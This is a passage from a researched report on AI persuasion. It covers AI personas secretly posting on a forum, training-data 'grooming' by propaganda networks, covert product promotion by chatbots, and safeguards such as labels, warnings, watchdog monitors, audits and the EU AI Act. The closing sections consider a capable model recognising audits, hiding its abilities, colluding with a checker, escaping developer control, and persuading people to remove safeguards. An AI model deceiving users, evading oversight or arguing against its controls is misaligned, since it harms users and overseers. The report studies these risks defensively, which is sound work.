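Users and other researchers were angry, mainly because nobody had agreed to take part. The forum's rules didn't allow undisclosed AI comments. Besides the rape victim, the accounts had posed as a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to their ethics committee. The researchers answered that they had checked every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that the public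 needed to know what AI could do. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment is the best evidence that AI personas can take part in a real community for months without its members noticing. It is weaker evidence of how persuasive they are. Many human comments on the forum are quick, low-effort remarks, and nobody randomly assigned users to human or AI replies. A delta shows that someone reported changing their mind right after an argument, but not whether they still held the new view a month later. A user persuaded by a victim's story was responding to invented evidence, which a human liar could also have supplied. The accounts also weren't a swarm, because people reviewed their comments and the accounts weren't working together towards one political goal.

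### AI in campaign advertising

American campaigns also used AI to make advertisements for the November 2026 midterm elections, but there is no good evidence yet on how the advertisements affected the vote.

AI lowers the cost of producing many versions of an advertisement, but not the cost of showing them to people. A campaign can test the versions and run the best one, but extra versions soon add little. By Hewitt and colleagues' figures for the 2020 presidential race, choosing from 100 advertisements instead of ten would raise the expected effect of the best one from about 1.3 points to about 1.6, if the 100 were as good on average as the ten and the tests picked the right one. Testing each advertisement on 800 people would require 80,000 people instead of 8,000. A deepfake might do more damage than an ordinary advertisement because it gives viewers false evidence, but an opponent can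 expose it.

### Whether conversation at scale is new

People who study influence operations disagree about how much these changes matter. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but whether those campaigns change public opinion remains an open question. Sceptics think cheap production changes little because attention is scarce. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* supports this view with case studies of operations that relied on mass-produced, provocative AI content and got very little engagement.

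The other side replies that these cases mostly use the IRA's old methods with cheaper writing, while an AI that can hold a realistic conversation with each of a million people does something the IRA could not have afforded. The contest with human experts makes this worry more serious, because conversations with AI moved opinions on policy by about 13 points, though the participants were paid to stay and read.

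The 2016 election gives a way to compare the two views. About 40,000 of the 14 million voters in the three decisive states, or 0.29%, would have had to switch sides. To find out whether AI personas could achieve that, we would need to know two things:

share of voters who switch = share who have a real conversation × share of those who change sides and stay changed

If personas could draw one voter in twenty into a serious conversation, nearly 6% of those voters would have to switch for good to produce 40,000 switches. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the persuasive effect of human canvassers in general elections was about zero. Personas might do better by persuading existing supporters to vote, since AI has proved good at getting people to act on views they already hold. About 80,000 extra voters would have had the same effect as 40,000 switches. Nobody has measured what share of voters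 AI personas can draw into serious conversations, or what share of those voters would switch. The first share may be harder to raise, because most people don't have long political conversations with strangers online.

The sceptics are right about comments and bulk posts, which have mostly failed with or without AI. Their argument is weaker for personas that spend months in a small community, where members already pay attention to each other, and for fake articles and recordings, which can reach people through journalists. These methods are old, but AI makes them available to groups that once lacked the language skills or staff.

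### Who controls the models

If AI becomes decisive in persuasion, having the best AI will be an advantage regardless of who is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that campaigns, lobbyists and charities with the most capable systems could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented advocates. A handful of companies build those systems and decide who may use them, and governments can pressure those companies.

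The advantage of having the best AI models may be smaller than it seems. Training can make even a small, freely available model fairly persuasive, so a campaign without access to the best models could still persuade people. If newer models are more persuasive mostly because they make more claims, their persuasiveness may also stop growing once they write as much as people are willing to read. A campaign with a weaker model could still persuade more people than its rival if it reached a larger audience.

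Whoever controls a chatbot that people already consult has a different kind of power, because they don't have to find an audience. Outsiders are trying to get some of that power by influencing what the models learn. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. The sites seem designed for the programs that collect text to train AI. Researchers call this "LLM (large language model) grooming". Alethea warns that Doppelgänger's fake news articles are already in Google's index, where chatbots could find and cite them.

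Some evidence suggests that such material can affect a model. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in AI training data. When the researchers trained openly available models on more of it, the models' answers became more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. A government that controls its country's press has an advantage in influencing models, even if it isn't trying to, because it shapes much of the text that anyone can collect in the country's language.

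But a more favourable answer from a chatbot is only the first step towards changing someone's mind. Outsiders who plant material on the web can't choose when a chatbot will use it or stop it from citing other sources. They have much less control than the chatbot's maker would, and even an assistant with secret instructions to argue for one side barely changed its users' views in eight weeks.

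## Whether safeguards can limit manipulation by AI

Sceptics expect people to learn to resist AI persuasion, while others fear they will learn too slowly. Safeguards might speed up this learning. Some aim to make people harder to persuade, and others to catch or restrain the persuader.

### Labels on AI content

Labels that identify a message as AI-written are meant to make readers discount it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

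Nearly everyone who saw the AI label (94.6%) believed it. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the shift differed by only 0.1 points between people who saw the label and people who saw no label. Chance could plausibly account for about two points either way, so a large protective effect is very unlikely.

The label called the AI an "expert", which may have given the messages authority as well as casting doubt on them, so a blunter label might do more to limit persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the messages' factual errors, and they collected the answers in 2024, when people knew less about AI.

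Labels seem to work better on pictures. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans posts containing misleading AI-made images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label barely changed how willing people were to share the post, though.

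The difference between text and pictures makes sense. A photograph is evidence because a camera was there, so someone who learns that there was no camera loses the reason to believe it. Learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

Labels do even less against a chatbot that promotes products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of those using an ordinary search page, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot that secretly promoted those books. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and marked each sponsored title, 56% still chose one, a drop that could be due to chance. Perhaps people saw no harm in taking a promoted book that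 sounded good.

All these experiments also assume that somebody honest applies the label. The fraudsters who imitated Arup's finance officer would not have labelled their video call.

### Warnings and training

Warning people that an AI may have been prompted to persuade them may work better than labeling its messages as AI-written. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short notice before a political conversation with an AI. The notice said that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that such models may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 48%.

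The benefit looks smaller in points. People who saw no warning moved by about 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced this by about 2.1 points. The percentage is higher than these figures imply because opinions moved much further on some topics than on others, and the two averages weight the topics differently. Telling people exactly which conclusion the AI would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

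The notice did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. But nobody has tested whether it would also make people resist an AI that was right, such as one correcting a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after the conversation, so it isn't clear how long the effect of one notice lasts.

Research on ordinary misinformation gives some idea of how well safeguards might limit manipulation by AI. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on "inoculation", which shows people a weakened example of a misleading technique or claim and explains what is wrong with it. The table gives the protective effect of two kinds of training, in standard deviations.

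| Training | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text about climate misinformation | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| The same text, read again after 8 days | not measured | not measured | 0.48 |
| A game in which players spread fake news | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect |

Videos also worked for up to a month. The effects lasted better in people who remembered more of the training, which suggests that reminders should help. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports effects lasting three months or more with reminders. But these studies tested resistance to fixed messages, whereas an AI can answer a trained person's objections.

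A chatbot could display a warning at the start of every conversation, so that forgetting would matter less. But people tend to stop noticing warnings they see every day, and a company secretly manipulating its users would have no reason to show them one.

### An AI that checks the other AI

A person can't check a chatbot's claims as fast as it makes them, but another AI could. This fact-checking would help less against a chatbot that misleads people with true but selective claims.

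Two recent trials tested assistants that look for manipulative tactics instead. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, pushed brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked and displayed a question to think about when a second AI detected such a tactic.

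People with no protection followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 72% of the time, while those who saw the alerts followed them 54% of the time. Half the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, compared with 13% of those who saw the alerts. People who had to type a reply to each alert before continuing followed the recommendations 63% of the time, which was not distinguishable from the rate with no protection.

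The rate was about 60% among people trained beforehand, a drop that could also be due to chance. With only 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to show whether live alerts work better than training. The alerts also didn't help people recognise manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they had a button for doing so.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the trial suggests. Researchers had scripted ten of the 28 replies each participant saw to be manipulative. In the group that could dismiss the alerts, the detector caught about 87% of the scripted replies and raised a false alarm on about 23% of the others. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative, which is probably still more than in ordinary use, the detector would correctly flag about nine of every 1,000 replies and wrongly flag about 224. Only one alert in 27 would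 be right, and most users would soon turn the detector off.

The other trial shows what better detection might achieve. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a secret harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the AI's third reply, some saw a notice that it might be manipulating them. From then on, tags marked each manipulative reply, and clicking a tag highlighted the phrase and explained the tactic. These people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's aim.

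But the researchers gave the system the manipulative AI's own plan for each reply, so it didn't have to detect anything itself. When an AI classifier worked from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. Two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. Some of the benefit may have come from warning people that the chatbot could be manipulative, since a general notice worked about as well as a specific one in Orchinik and Rand's study.

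Users would also have to trust the checker. If the company that makes the chatbot also supplies the checker, it can make both favour the same side. Users would come to trust a checker that is nearly always right, as the politician trusted her AI adviser, and it could exploit that trust in the same way. A checker could also mislead users by mistake. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that faulty monitors have steered people away from accurate information. They built their detector on an openly available model so that it could eventually run on a user's own device, outside the chatbot company's control. That would help with conflicts of interest, but two models that learned from much of the same text may still make the same errors.

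### Testing chatbots from outside

An audit requires no effort from users. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can find it. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same thousand everyday questions each week and look for changes in its answers. If someone had told it to promote a basic income, the term would start to appear in answers about budgeting and job loss. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether any single reply was manipulative, which human judges find hard, because the change itself would be evidence.

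Audits also benefit because persuasion works less well when it is hidden. When Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro told their chatbots to hide their intentions, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61% to 41%. The chatbots still led people to choose sponsored books nearly twice as often as the search page did. Under 10% of the products that shoppers identified as promoted actually were, counting shoppers who noticed nothing as zero. Comparing thousands of answers could reveal a preference that individual shoppers missed.

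But an audit could miss a good deal:

- **Targeted manipulation.** Suppose a chatbot manipulates only 2% of its users. If an auditor's 200 test accounts resembled a random sample of users, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would belong to the targeted group. If the chatbot picked out lonely people from months of conversation, new test accounts might never qualify.
- **Recognised tests.** A company could spot the auditor's accounts and give them clean answers, as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they were being tested. A capable model might do the same without its maker's knowledge.
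- **Old bias.** Comparing this week's answers with last week's reveals nothing about a slant that was there from the start.
- **Omissions.** A chatbot that leaves out one side's arguments need not say anything false or unusual.

Users could help auditors by donating real conversations, but these often include health problems, work secrets and other people's names. Audits are therefore most promising against a company that wants to influence everyone in the same direction, and much weaker against an AI looking for a few people to exploit.

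### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could demand proof that there is a person behind each account. In the simplest version, users upload a passport or driving licence. Researchers have also proposed digital "personhood credentials", which a trusted body would issue after checking once that someone is a real person. Holders could then use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are, and the site could allow each holder only one account.

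This would make it much harder to create a thousand accounts in a day, as the Doppelgänger operation apparently did. It would also protect small communities from groups of AI personas that pretend to be neighbours. It wouldn't stop a real person from posting AI-written propaganda or affect a chatbot that people knowingly consult.

Determined operators could also rent credentials from people who need money. If each cost $50 a month, a thousand would cost $50,000 a month, about 4% of what the project behind the Internet Research Agency was spending each month in 2016. Identity checks would therefore deter fraudsters and hobbyists more than governments.

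The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A dissident may have good reason not to show a passport to a social network, and a government that issues credentials could refuse them to its critics. Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos, many of them submitted to prove age. Cryptographic credentials would avoid much of this, but somebody would still have to check people's documents or biometrics before issuing them, and people without identity documents could lose the ability to speak online.

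### Laws against manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
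3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation applies even if the company doesn't intend the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans took effect in February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator had announced a fine under the manipulation ban by the end of 2025, and many member states had missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce it.

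The ban's conditions exclude many cases. A chatbot that secretly promotes a basic income may change an opinion without causing any particular decision, and significant harm would be hard to show. Sponsored e-books cause almost no harm. The ban best fits cases where an AI companion deceives someone into making a ruinous investment or hurting themselves. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, which researchers can establish for groups but hardly ever for an individual.

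American states mostly require disclosure instead. Since 2019, California has prohibited using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Its law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires them to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and, every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. Injured users can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companies to give such reminders to all users of AI companions at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

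These laws should help against machines that pretend to be people, at least where operators comply. They are unlikely to do much about persuasion, because AI persuades people even when they know it is AI. The three-hour reminders would also miss most users, since participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day.

### Thresholds set by AI companies

Companies can test a model before anyone outside uses it. OpenAI's first safety framework tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and models acting on their own. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion that April.

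Under the new version, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

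Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the list of risks it was only researching. He thinks a company can't keep itself safe by defending only against attacks it can describe in detail. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI's reasoning is sound for election propaganda, which is old, works slowly and faces opposition. It is weaker for an AI that escapes human control by persuading people, a case that could meet every criterion. The framework partly covers this case under other names. Its research list includes models that carry out long attacks unaided, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed", and models that deceive people to get around safeguards. But a company that looks for persuasion only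 as part of an attack could overlook a model that has become unusually persuasive in ordinary conversation.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model that reaches such a level could pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

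To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) uses randomised experiments on beliefs and behaviour, like those of Akbulut and colleagues. Some participants talk to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, some talk to an AI without such instructions, and the rest get information without an AI. The experiments measure how well the model manipulates people and how often it tries to. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, and deciding where it lies is hard because "substantially" doesn't specify an amount. A ten-point shift in opinion on an obscure policy may be harmless, while a model with no effect on the average person could still ruin one in a thousand. Researchers also have to infer the risk of the worst outcomes from experiments with small stakes and willing volunteers.

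### Safeguards against a far more capable system

Labels would matter little against a system far more persuasive than today's. Warnings might still help, but if a warning halved an AI's effect, a doubling of the AI's persuasiveness would cancel the benefit. Audits and company tests would still be worthwhile, particularly before release, but a very capable model might recognise them and behave well, or hide what it can do. An AI checker would have to be nearly as capable as the system it was watching, and independent enough not to cooperate with it. Laws could influence the companies that build such a system, but fines would not deter an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

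Safeguards are most likely to work when they don't depend on any one person detecting a deception. A bank can require a second employee to confirm a large transfer by calling a number already on file. A laboratory can require several people to approve any change to an AI's access, make them wait a day, and let them speak to one another without the AI present. Such rules limit what the AI gains from persuading one person. At Arup, a call to head office before the first transfer might have prevented the whole loss.

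Even these rules have weak points. A second approver adds little protection if the same fake video convinces both employees. An AI could also try to persuade the people who write the rules that the rules are slow, expensive and no longer necessary. This argument might be especially persuasive if the AI had given good advice for years.
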